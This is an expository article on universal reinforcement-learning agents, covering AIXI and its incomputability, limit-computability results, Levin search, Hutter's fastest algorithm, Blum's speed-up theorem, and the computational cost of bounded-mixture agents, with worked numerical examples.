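# Universal agents built from bounded programs: optimality guarantees and feasibility

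## What a universal agent is and why it has to be bounded

A universal agent is designed to perform well in every environment in a very large class, typically all environments that a computer program can generate. The standard ideal is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its environment, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so some researchers look for finite procedures to replace it. Hutter (2003) set out the question behind this work in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If some program of l bits behaves intelligently using at most t computation steps per action, can one write down an agent that does as well without knowing which program it is?

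Only about 2^l programs have l bits or fewer, so one could run each of them for t steps and use the best output. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficulty is deciding which output is best, and AIXI provides the standard for that.

### The interaction cycle

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter models both as Turing machines (the standard abstract computer) that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape and reads percepts from the other, and the environment does the reverse. Each machine also has a private work tape.

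A policy is a rule that maps the history so far, a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁, to the next action. Any program that reads percepts and prints actions in the right order is a policy, so we can look for a good agent by searching among programs. The whole history serves as the state, so every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, and the setting does not assume that situations repeat.

The agent aims for a large sum of rewards rₖ + … + rₘ, where m is the last cycle that counts. The number of cycles from k to m is the horizon. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games with one move per cycle and a reward of 1 only after a win. An agent with a horizon of one cycle would play terribly, because almost no single move brings a reward. Hutter assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, that the horizon is finite, and that rewards are bounded and never negative. The last two assumptions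 determine what a computer can approximate.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

If the designer knew the environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation, however long. The designer of a universal agent does not know it, and Hutter puts a weighted sum of all candidates in its place. A candidate is any program q that reads actions and prints percepts. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The result is the universal mixture, written with the Greek letter ξ (xi):

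ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with q(a₁…aₖ) = e₁…eₖ

The probability-like value ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) is the sum of the weights 2^(−length(q)) over all programs q that print exactly the percepts e₁…eₖ when they read exactly the actions a₁…aₖ. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. No program's code may begin with the complete code of another, which keeps the sum of all weights at or below 1. Program lengths depend on the choice of programming language, so ξ does too.

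The programs in the sum are deterministic, yet ξ covers random environments too. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, states that ξ is at least 2^(−K(μ)−c) times the probability under any computable environment μ, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ and c is a constant. From this he derives that the expected squared differences between ξ and the true environment, summed over all cycles, stay below K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. The predictions therefore converge to the truth, but only along the history that actually happens. The theorem does not cover what would have followed from other actions, so an agent that predicts well may still act poorly.

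AIXI uses ξ where an informed agent would use the true environment:

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here, argmax means the action that makes the rest of the line largest, Σ means the sum over all possible percepts, and max means the largest result over all possible actions. The agent takes the action aₖ with the highest expected total reward from cycle k to cycle m, weighting each possible future by its probability under ξ and assuming that every later action is also the best one available. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action.

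Dividing this weighted sum by ξ of the history so far gives the action's value, which is the expected reward up to the horizon. Hutter often leaves out the division because it rescales the sums for all actions by the same factor and so cannot change the choice.

As an example of the formula, suppose that only two environment programs existed, q₁ with 3 bits and q₂ with 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 under both programs, or right, which gives 0 under q₁ and 3 under q₂. With a horizon of one cycle, left scores 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32 and right scores 3/32, so AIXI goes left. Since left gives the same reward under both programs, the agent learns nothing from it and never finds out whether right would have been better.

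With a horizon of three cycles, the sum changes. Going right once distinguishes the two programs. If the reward is 0, only q₁ remains possible, and two moves to the left bring the total to 2. If the reward is 3, only q₂ remains possible, and two more moves to the right bring the total to 9. Starting with right therefore scores 2 · 1/8 + 9 · 1/32 = 17/32, compared with 15/32 for starting with left.

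| Horizon | Score of left first | Score of right first | AIXI's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 5/32 | 3/32 | left |
| 2 cycles | 10/32 | 10/32 | tie |
| 3 cycles | 15/32 | 17/32 | right |

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It explores when the horizon is long enough for the information to pay.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

The real mixture contains infinitely many programs, and many of them never finish. One may print three percepts and then loop forever. No general method can distinguish a program that loops forever from one that is slow; this is the halting problem. For instance, we could add to the example a third program of 40 bits that has run for a billion steps without printing a percept. If it eventually prints one and gives a small reward for going right, it breaks the tie at a horizon of two cycles.

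A computer can approximate ξ from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps each in turn, and adds 2^(−ℓ(q)) to a running total whenever a program q has finished printing the given percepts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes this procedure for Solomonoff's prior, the older counterpart of ξ for prediction without actions. The total never decreases and converges to the correct value, but the procedure never gives a bound on the remaining error. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, formally define a function f as lower semicomputable if there is a computable function φ(x, n) that never decreases as n grows and converges to f(x). Older papers call such functions "enumerable".

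Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions, so we can't filter out the programs that stop producing output. The probabilities that ξ assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions, even by a method that avoids computing ξ. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Then one could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives reward 1 in every cycle from the first departure onwards. This environment is computable, so it has positive weight in ξ. In it, AIXI receives only zeros and learns to expect them, so the value of its own policy falls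 towards 0. The value of departing is always at least the environment's initial weight in ξ (with values scaled so that the best possible is 1), because the environment is consistent with every percept so far and its share of ξ therefore never drops below that weight. Eventually departing has the higher value, so AIXI, which always takes the action of highest value, must depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

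The argument works for every choice of programming language, but finite horizons require one precaution. Only finitely many policies differ within a fixed number of cycles m, so the right one fits in a finite lookup table, and some program prints that table even if nobody knows which program. Leike and Hutter therefore treat finite-horizon AIXI as a function that takes the horizon m as input and must return the right policy for each m.

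### Approximation in the limit

There are degrees of incomputability. A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of answers that eventually converges to the correct one. The answers may be too high at some steps and too low at others, and the program need not signal when it has reached the correct one. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since an ideal that isn't would be useless as a guide to practical research, but they state in the abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. Hutter had written in 2003 that AIXI's output is "still approximable", by which he meant limit computable. The two statements are more or less compatible because they concern different versions of AIXI.

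Hutter's statement applies to the finite-horizon version, where the formula contains finitely many sums and maxima and rewards are never negative. A computer can therefore approach both the weighted sum and ξ from below. Dividing the approximation of the weighted sum by that of ξ of the history gives an estimate that may rise or fall but converges, so the values of all actions are limit computable. If one action is strictly better than the others, its estimate eventually stays highest and the output settles, as Hutter wrote. His statement is too strong when actions tie, because their estimates can keep overtaking each other as they approach the same number. The output may then switch between the tied actions forever, although every sufficiently late output is an optimal action.

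Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring only an ε-optimal policy, one whose value after every possible history is less than a small number ε below the best possible value. To find one, they replace each value with a nearby point on a grid of spacing ε/2 and compare the grid points, so the procedure never has to decide whether two values are exactly equal. For finite horizons, this makes an ε-optimal AIXI limit computable. ε can also shrink towards 0 over the agent's lifetime at any computable rate.

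An infinite horizon creates a separate problem. Discounting rewards by factors with a finite sum keeps the total finite, but the definition of value then matters. Hutter's 2005 book used what Leike and Hutter call the iterative definition, which computes the value up to a last cycle m and then lets m grow without limit. A history counts only if it reaches cycle m, so in the limit only histories that never end count. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops producing percepts, while the other gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. An agent that maximises iterative value chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter prove that under this definition, for some choices of programming language, not even an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable.

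The recursive definition counts each reward in the cycle it arrives in, weighted by the probability of the history up to then. Since rewards are never negative, extending m never decreases the sum, which restores limit computability.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | not computable; limit computability unsettled | limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, iterative value | not limit computable | not limit computable |
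| Infinite horizon, recursive value | not computable; limit computability unsettled | limit computable |

The entries come from Leike and Hutter, and the two negative results in the middle row hold for particular programming languages. Only that row fully supports the unqualified claim in their abstract. For the other two versions, they place exact AIXI somewhere between "not computable" and one level above limit computability, but don't determine exactly where.

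The missing probability in ξ can be interpreted as a chance that the world ends, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for doing so. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, and they show that one can also recover the recursive value function from that interpretation.

Limit computability is not enough for an agent that must act by a deadline. The program never marks an answer as final, and Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use. A usable construction has to stop after a known number of steps, so it needs a different kind of guarantee.

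### What a guarantee consists of

The constructed agent is guaranteed to match every program in a stated set, called the comparison class. A theorem of this type also needs a measure of performance, which defines what matching means, and the agent requires some amount of computation. AIXI is the extreme case. Its comparison class contains every policy, its measure is value under ξ in every cycle and after every history, and no finite amount of computation suffices.

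The comparison class is the set of programs that are at most l bits long and use at most t steps per cycle. The best conceivable result would be an agent that matches all of them and itself uses only t steps per cycle. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, by analogy with the fact that no probability distribution computable within a given time is universal for all distributions computable within that time. He aims instead for an agent that uses c · t steps per cycle, where c = 2^l because the agent runs every candidate program. This constant does not grow with the agent's age, but for l = 100 it is about 10^30.

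Choosing how to measure a program's performance is harder than choosing how to measure the computation it uses. Value under ξ would be the natural measure of performance, but a bounded agent cannot compute it and so cannot use it to rank candidate programs. AIXItl, Hutter's own bounded agent, instead ranks programs by the value estimates they output along with their actions, and it admits only programs with a proof that these estimates are never too high. A guarantee based on such a substitute is useful only to the extent that the substitute reflects value under ξ.

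The bound l limits only the length of a program's code, not its working memory. The abstract of Hutter's 2000 report can suggest otherwise, because it describes an agent superior to any other "time t and space l bounded agent", and "space" in computer science normally means working memory. But the report's algorithm runs all programs of length at most l, and the 2003 abstract uses "length l" instead. A program of a few dozen bits can fill a tape with a million symbols if it has the time. Only t limits memory, because a Turing machine needs at least one step for every new cell it writes on. Since the candidates keep their work tapes from one cycle to the next, each may add up to t cells in every cycle, and an agent that runs all 2^l of them has to store every tape.

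## Searching all programs for one problem: Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

When answers are easy to check, we don't have to judge the candidate programs themselves, because a correct answer is equally good whichever program produced it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes a series of trial divisions, but one multiplication, 89 · 97, confirms the result. Such a task is an inversion problem: given a function g that is quick to compute and a value x, find some y with g(y) = x. For factoring, g multiplies two numbers. Finding a proof of a theorem is another inversion problem, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line.

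### Levin search

If two programs might each solve an inversion problem and nobody knows which is faster, one can run both in parallel, give each half of the computing time, and stop at the first answer that passes the check. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* applies the idea to two standard ways to search a tree of possibilities. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before starting the next, while breadth-first search explores all branches level by level. Breadth-first search is often preferable, but it can fill the computer's fast memory and then slow down by a factor of 10,000 or more. Running both searches in parallel takes at most twice as long as the faster one.

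Leonid Levin extended this to all programs in a 1973 paper. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract. Levin says he submitted the paper after friends urged him to publish everything he had before the Soviet authorities cut off his access to journals.

Levin search can't divide its time equally among infinitely many programs, so it gives each program p of l(p) bits the fraction 2^(−l(p)). Like the weights in ξ, these fractions add up to at most 1. The search checks every output and stops at the first correct one. If computing and checking p's answer takes t steps, the whole search takes at most 2^(l(p)) · t steps (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the smallest such product bounds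 the search time.

For a program that needs a million steps, including the check, the bound depends heavily on the program's length:

| Length of p | Factor 2^l(p) | Total steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | about 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 · 10^18 | about 1.2 · 10^24 | 37 million years |

The relative slowdown stays the same for larger inputs. If p is 20 bits long and needs a billion steps to factor a longer number, Levin search still takes at most about a million times as long as p. In this sense, Levin search is the fastest algorithm for every inversion problem, up to a multiplicative constant.

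### Dividing the time among programs

An ordinary computer has to take turns. Hutter describes a schedule called SIMPLE, which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proposed. It numbers all programs and runs them one step at a time in this order:

1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …

Program 1 runs in every second step, program 2 in every fourth, and program 3 in every eighth. Program k first runs at step 2^(k−1) and then once every 2^k steps. If program k needs t steps to find and check an answer, SIMPLE finishes within 2^k · t + 2^(k−1) steps.

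The exponent here is the program's place in the list, which is much larger than its length. If the list contains all strings of bits in order of length, a 20-bit program comes after more than a million shorter ones. Its factor under SIMPLE is at least 2^1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Under Levin search, its factor is about a million.

Li and Vitányi's other schedule, SEARCH, avoids this by working in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of fewer than i bits from the beginning for 2^i · 2^(−l(p)) steps. The shares 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. The 20-bit program in the table gets 524,288 steps in phase 39, which is too few, but 1,048,576 in phase 40, which is enough. All 40 phases together take fewer than 2^41 steps, or about 2.2 · 10^12.

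The last phase can be almost twice as long as necessary, and all earlier phases together take less time than the last, so the total stays below 4 · 2^l(p) · t. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives half this figure, which is correct when the last phase is exactly long enough.

Hutter points out that SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor, because SEARCH is itself a program with a fixed place in SIMPLE's list, and SIMPLE runs it at regular intervals. Li and Vitányi had suggested that SIMPLE scales worse for programs far down the list. The constant is enormous, and Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice.

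Levin describes the order of the search with a complexity measure, Kt. For an answer y, Kt is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t over all programs p that produce y, where t again includes the check. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps gives a value of about 40, and so does a 30-bit program that takes a thousand steps. Levin search generates all answers with a Kt of up to k in about 2^k steps. Kt applies to a single task, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's theorem, whereas the usual measures of difficulty describe how running time grows over a class of inputs.

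Each unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time, so the programming language matters a lot. Levin doubts that the constants have to be large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet people prove theorems, so they must have some fairly universal and efficient way of guessing. He admits that this is only a feeling. The formal question remains open. It asks whether any algorithm for a problem such as colouring graphs with three colours is so good that no other algorithm beats it by a factor of 10 on infinitely many inputs.

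### Reusing earlier solutions

Each additional bit of program length doubles the search time, so shortening useful programs would speed up the search. Chedid describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to keep the solutions to earlier problems and let new programs call them by a short reference. A program that consists of a few such calls can be far shorter than the code it uses.

Schmidhuber replaces 2^(−l(p)) with an arbitrary probability P(p), so the search time is roughly t/P(p). Raising a program's probability from 2^−60 to 2^−20 has the same effect as cutting 40 bits from its code. In an earlier method, Adaptive Levin Search, he and his colleagues raised the probability of each program that had solved a task and lowered the others. They had to guess the size of the adjustment, and an adjustment that suited one task could slow down the next by an unknown amount.

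His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) limits the possible loss. When OOPS solves a task, it permanently stores the successful program. For the next task, it spends half of its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program, and the other half on new programs, which may also copy or call stored code. The split slows the search by at most a factor of 2 compared with spending all the time on the better half, and doubling the time limits from phase to phase slows it by another factor of 2.

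Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The shortest solution for 30 disks takes 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion. He first trained OOPS on a simpler task that also requires recursion, printing k ones followed by k twos, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. Reusing the earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster. This is good evidence that experience can reduce the constant, but Schmidhuber also made the right programs easier to find by choosing the training sequence and supplying instructions suited to the puzzle.

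### When nobody can check the answer

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. As far as he knew in 2002, checking a product took at least on the order of n^2.81 steps, which is also how long Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes to compute the product.

Sheffield's *asymptotes in asymptotics* (2023) shows that a randomised check avoids this problem. To test whether A · B = C, choose a random column v of zeros and ones, compute B · v, multiply the result by A, and compare it with C · v. This takes on the order of n² steps. If C is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible columns, so the probability of missing the error with 20 random columns is less than one in a million. Levin search tests many candidates, so it has to repeat the check more often for later ones to keep the overall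 chance of error small. Any method needs n² steps to write down the product, so the check increases the running time by at most a constant factor. Levin search therefore works for matrix multiplication if one accepts a small risk of error.

Levin search does not work for problems whose answers cannot be checked. If a program reports that no assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, for example, its answer contains nothing to check, whereas a satisfying assignment could be checked against the formula. Hutter's algorithm handles such problems by requiring a proof in advance that the program is correct, so its individual answers don't need checking.

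### Hutter's algorithm

The user supplies a specification p*, which may be a slow program or any formal definition of the function to compute. Hutter's algorithm, called M here, computes p*(x) for a given input x by running three processes side by side, which receive 10, 10 and 80 per cent of the computing time.

Process A goes through all proofs in a formal logical system, from shorter to longer. It looks for proofs whose last line has the form

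for all y: p(y) = p*(y) and t(y) ≥ time_p(y)

This line states that program p gives the right output for every input and that another program, t, computes an upper bound on p's running time. Whenever process A finds such a proof, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list.

Process B evaluates the time bounds for the input x. It runs the programs t on the list in parallel, giving each a 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) share of the computation time, and records which program p has the lowest bound so far.

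Process C runs programs that compute the answer, in periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. In each period, it takes the program with the lowest bound so far and runs it on x from the beginning. If the program finishes within the period, M prints its output and stops. While the list is still empty, process C runs p*.

Hutter proves that for every program p on which process A can find a suitable proof, with time bound t_p,

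time_M(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p

Here time_M(x) is the total running time of M, and time_tp(x) is the time needed to evaluate the bound t_p(x). The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know p, its time bound or the proof beforehand.

### Where the constants come from

The additive constant c_p comes from the search for a proof. Suppose that the shortest suitable proof about p has s bits. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) candidates of at most that length. To check one, process A goes through its lines, of which there are at most about s, and tests whether each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Finding the earlier lines takes on the order of s steps, so checking a whole proof takes O(s²) steps, that is, at most a constant times s². Since process A has a tenth of the computing time, the pair (p, t_p) is on the list by the time

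T_A ≤ 10 · 2^(s+1) · O(s²)

Process B also has a tenth of the time and gives t_p a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) of it. It therefore knows the value of t_p(x) by the time

T_B ≤ T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x)

Process C may be running a slower program at that moment, in a period of k₀ steps. The earlier periods together took about k₀ steps, and process C has 80 per cent of the time, so k₀ is at most 0.8 · T_B. If t_p(x) is below 2k₀, the next period is long enough for p. By the end of that period, process C has used fewer than 4k₀ steps in total, so the elapsed time is at most 4k₀/0.8 ≤ 4 · T_B.

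If t_p(x) is larger, process C continues until it reaches a period longer than t_p(x). The first such period has at most 2 · t_p(x) steps, and together with all earlier periods it takes fewer than 4 · t_p(x). Dividing by 0.8 gives the factor of 5 in the theorem. In either case, M finishes within 4 · T_B + 5 · t_p(x), and inserting T_B gives the constants:

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(s+1) · O(s²)

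M's search still takes exponential time, but the exponential factors no longer multiply the running time of p. Process A doesn't use the input, so finding the proof takes the same time for every x. Process B is a Levin search, but it runs only the time bounds, which are often quick to evaluate. Process C does the long computation, running one program at a time.

Suppose that p has 60 bits and takes 10^40 steps, and that a 20-bit program computes its exact running time in 1,000 steps. Levin search could need 2^60 · 10^40, or about 10^58 steps. In Hutter's bound, the first term is 5 · 10^40 and the second is about 5 · 10^28. The bound also includes the constant c_p, which becomes negligible for sufficiently large inputs.

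The advantage disappears if p has no time bound that is quick to evaluate. Counting p's steps while running it always gives a bound, but evaluating that bound takes as long as running p. The total is then (5 + d_p) times p's running time plus c_p, which brings back the exponential factor. Hutter expects this for the travelling salesman problem and for many numerical programs that provably reach the right answer after an unpredictable time.

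Giving process C a larger share of the time can reduce the factor of 5 to any value above 4, but c_p and d_p grow. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later told him any value above 1 was possible. The analysis assumes that the machine can switch between programs without loss. Without parallel processing, processes A and B take up to four times as long.

### Multiplying matrices with Hutter's algorithm

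The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes n² · (2n − 1) operations, so 2n³ is a valid time bound. Strassen's method takes at most c · n^2.81 for some constant c. A program can compute either bound in O((log n)²) steps. If we give M the school method as its specification, M therefore runs in about 5c · n^2.81 steps for large n, even though the specification does not use Strassen's idea. If a still faster method exists and can be proved to work in, for example, d · n² · log n steps, M already matches it up to the factor of 5, even if no one has discovered it.

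Large n means something extreme here. Suppose that the shortest proof about the faster method has 1,000 bits, and set the unknown constant in O(s²) to 1. Then

c_p = 40 · 2^1,001 · 1,000² ≈ 8.6 · 10^308

The school method takes this many steps only when n is about 7.5 · 10^102, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain for smaller matrices. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500, or about 3 · 10^150, make no sense within this universe. The assumed proof is also very short, since a thousand bits are only 125 characters of ordinary text. A complete formal proof that Strassen's method is correct and fast would probably need many more, and each additional bit doubles c_p.

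If a user runs M repeatedly, process A can continue where it stopped, so M spends the time c_p only once. This doesn't help if spending it even once is infeasible. Hutter suggests replacing the blind enumeration with a good theorem prover. He also mentions special forms of proof that a computer can check exponentially faster in some circumstances. He thinks these might reduce both constants to roughly their logarithms, but calls the idea speculative.

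Chedid proposes a version without the additive constant. His algorithm applies Levin search to proofs in phases, doubling the time limit T each time, and he claims that it takes O(s²) · t_p(x) steps in total, where s is the length of the proof in bits. His analysis assumes that the algorithm stops in a phase with T ≤ t_p(x), but the algorithm only reaches proofs of s bits once T is at least 2^s. With a 1,000-bit proof, it must run for more than 2^1,000 steps even if p would take a second. The algorithm therefore still has the waiting time that Hutter states explicitly as c_p, and the claimed bound fails whenever t_p(x) is too small compared with that waiting time.

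### Blum's speed-up theorem

M competes only with programs that have a proof of correctness, a restriction that Levin search does not have for inversion problems. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that a good rule of thumb for factoring might have no proof of its correctness or running time. Levin search would still benefit from such a rule, even though M would not use it. A theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967 rules out an algorithm that keeps M's generality without requiring proofs.

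Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, even if we disregard constant factors. For every program that solves such a problem, another needs only about the square root of the first one's running time on all sufficiently large inputs. Van Emde Boas (1975) states the general version in *Ten Years of Speedup*, where any computable function, however fast it grows, can determine the size of the speed-up.

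Sheffield's construction for the square root defines a problem whose answer is 0 or 1 for each input length n. To set the answers, it lists all programs in alphabetical order. At length n, it runs the first n programs, giving program i a budget of 2^(2^(n−i)) steps, so earlier programs get far more time. Among the programs that finish within their budgets, it takes the first one not yet crossed off, crosses it off, and defines the right answer at length n as the opposite of that program's output.

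A program that the procedure crosses off gives a wrong answer at that length, so it doesn't solve the problem. Each time program i finishes within its budget, the procedure crosses off either program i or one of the i − 1 programs before it. Program i can therefore finish within its budget at most i − 1 times without being crossed off. If it solves the problem, it must exceed its budget on all but finitely many lengths.

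This procedure uses most of its steps to run the first few programs, because their budgets are the largest. Each of them matters at no more than one length, the length at which the procedure crosses it off. A program that stores these lengths and answers for the first k programs in a small table doesn't have to run them, so it takes only about 2^(2^(n−k)) steps. Given any program i that solves the problem, choosing k = i + 1 gives a program that takes about the square root of program i's minimum time. For n − i = 5, this reduces 4.3 billion steps to 65,536.

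The right table exists for every k, but no general method can find it. A program that has exceeded its budget so far may or may not finish within it at some later length. Van Emde Boas notes that it is enough to know how many of the first k programs the procedure will ever cross off. This number lies between 0 and k, so one of only k + 1 candidates is the faster program, but there is no general way to tell which.

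This explains why M doesn't contradict Blum's theorem. A computer can list all programs that have a correctness proof, as process A does. Van Emde Boas recounts Blum's argument that, for a large enough speed-up, no such list can contain a faster replacement for every program that solves the problem. If one did, running the whole list in parallel would be only moderately slower than each program on it, yet the list would have to contain a program much faster than this combination. Some of the faster programs in Blum's theorem therefore have no correctness proof, so M never considers them. Inversion problems don't have this difficulty if we count the time for checking, because Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than any program that solves them.

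The proof system that M searches cannot prove M correct. M gives right answers only if that system proves no false statements about programs, so a proof within the system that M is correct would also prove the system consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent, sufficiently strong system. Peter van Emde Boas pointed this out to Hutter. Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000) had called a similarly built program provably equivalent to p*, and the 2002 paper corrects this. One can still prove M correct by reasoning from outside the system.

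In Blum's problem, faster programs need longer tables, but Hutter shows that long programs have no such advantage under his restriction to proofs. If the specification for M is the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, the resulting program is only a constant number of bits longer than that specification and obeys the same time bound with slightly different constants. One of the shortest programs for a function is therefore also one of the fastest, at least for very large inputs.

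### Why neither method yields an agent

Levin search needs a test that recognises a correct answer, and an agent has no such test for its actions. The agent sees the reward for the action it took but not the rewards that other actions would have brought, and a good action may bring no reward until many cycles later. The agent also cannot try actions until one passes, because each action changes the history. Hutter therefore lists reinforcement learning, the general problem of learning to act from rewards, among the problems that do not fit Levin search.

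Hutter's algorithm M needs a specification of the right output. He shows how to adapt M to a continuing stream of inputs and outputs with only a slightly larger d_p, so it can handle an exchange of actions and percepts. But M's theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, such as finding "the best action in an unknown environment" without a definition of "best". AIXI defines it precisely, but no program computes AIXI's actions, so process A would search forever without finding a program to put on its list. AIXItl, an earlier algorithm that Hutter describes as a precursor of M, uses proofs about value estimates instead of proofs that actions are correct. Another option is to change the definition of the best action by replacing ξ with a mixture that a computer can evaluate.

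## Averaging over bounded models of the world

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula and replace ξ with a finite sum. The agent still weighs every possible future up to the horizon, but it considers only environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. This agent appears in Hutter's April 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In 2003, Hutter again worked out how much computation it needs before abandoning it in favour of AIXItl.

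### The bounded mixture

A candidate here is a model ρ, a program that computes how probable a series of percepts is, given the agent's actions. The bounded mixture is

ξ_tl(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ), over all models ρ with at most l bits and at most t steps

There are about 2^l models, and a computer can stop each one after t steps, so the halting problem no longer matters. As l and t grow without limit, ξ_tl approaches ξ. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward under an average of all the models, in which each model counts according to its weight and how well it predicted the history.

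A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. For every model ρ in the class and every history, therefore,

ξ_tl(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ)

Hutter calls this property multiplicative dominance. If a 20-bit model describes the environment exactly, the mixture gives every history at least about a millionth of its true probability, however long it is. Each bad prediction reduces this fraction, so a mixture that kept predicting badly would eventually fall below the limit. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) proves more generally that a mixture's total prediction error is at most −ln of a model's weight, plus a term for how far that model is from the true environment. A mixture therefore keeps predicting badly only if the class contains no good model. For the exact 20-bit model, the bound is 20 · ln 2, or about 14, over the agent's whole life.

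As with ξ, good predictions don't guarantee good actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a bad choice of weights can keep even AIXI from learning to act optimally. Its example is Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which gives a high weight to an environment that gives no reward forever once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never discovers that this environment is not the real one. If a short, fast program computes the policy, such an environment also fits within the bounds l and t.

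The cut-off can also exclude the true environment. In the earlier example with two programs, going right gave a reward of 3 only under the 5-bit program q₂. With l = 4, only the 3-bit program q₁ remains, under which going right gives no reward. The agent then goes left at every horizon, even if q₂ is the true environment. If it ever received a reward of 3, its only model would give the history a probability of zero. Every action would then score zero, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents typically work well only if their class of hypotheses contains the true environment.

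Hutter thinks that many interesting problems fit within reasonable bounds. When the task is to minimise a function or classify examples, the environment is often easy to compute. Strategic games are harder because the environment contains an opponent who may be difficult to simulate. Some physical environments, such as the chemistry of biomolecules, are also hard to compute.

### The cost of planning

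The cost per cycle follows from the formula. Each cycle of lookahead branches over all actions and then over all percepts. With |A| actions, |E| percepts and a horizon of h cycles, there are (|A| · |E|)^h possible futures. For each future, the agent needs its probability under up to 2^l models, each of which may take t steps. The total is on the order of

(|A| · |E|)^h · 2^l · t

A naive program would also recompute the whole history in every cycle, which adds a factor that grows with the agent's age. Hutter states that an optimised program can avoid this.

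Suppose the agent has 4 actions, 16 percepts and a horizon of 10 cycles. Each cycle multiplies the number of futures by 64, or 2^6, so the planning factor is 2^60, about 1.2 · 10^18. The following table assumes models of up to 20 bits, 1,000 steps per model and a billion steps per second, and ignores constant factors.

| Horizon | Planning factor | Time per action, environment known | Time per action, bounded mixture |
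|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 2^6 | 64 microseconds | 67 seconds |
| 2 cycles | 2^12 | 4 milliseconds | 72 minutes |
| 5 cycles | 2^30 | 18 minutes | 36 years |
| 10 cycles | 2^60 | 36,500 years | 38 billion years |

In every row, an agent that doesn't know its environment takes about a million times as long to plan. But at a horizon of 10 cycles, planning is already infeasible even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

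### Hutter's objection

The last two columns differ by a factor of 2^l in every row, so the universal agent takes at most about 2^l times as long as an agent that knows the right model and plans with it by brute force. Hutter was aiming for this kind of constant factor, but he calls the brute-force agents "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view".

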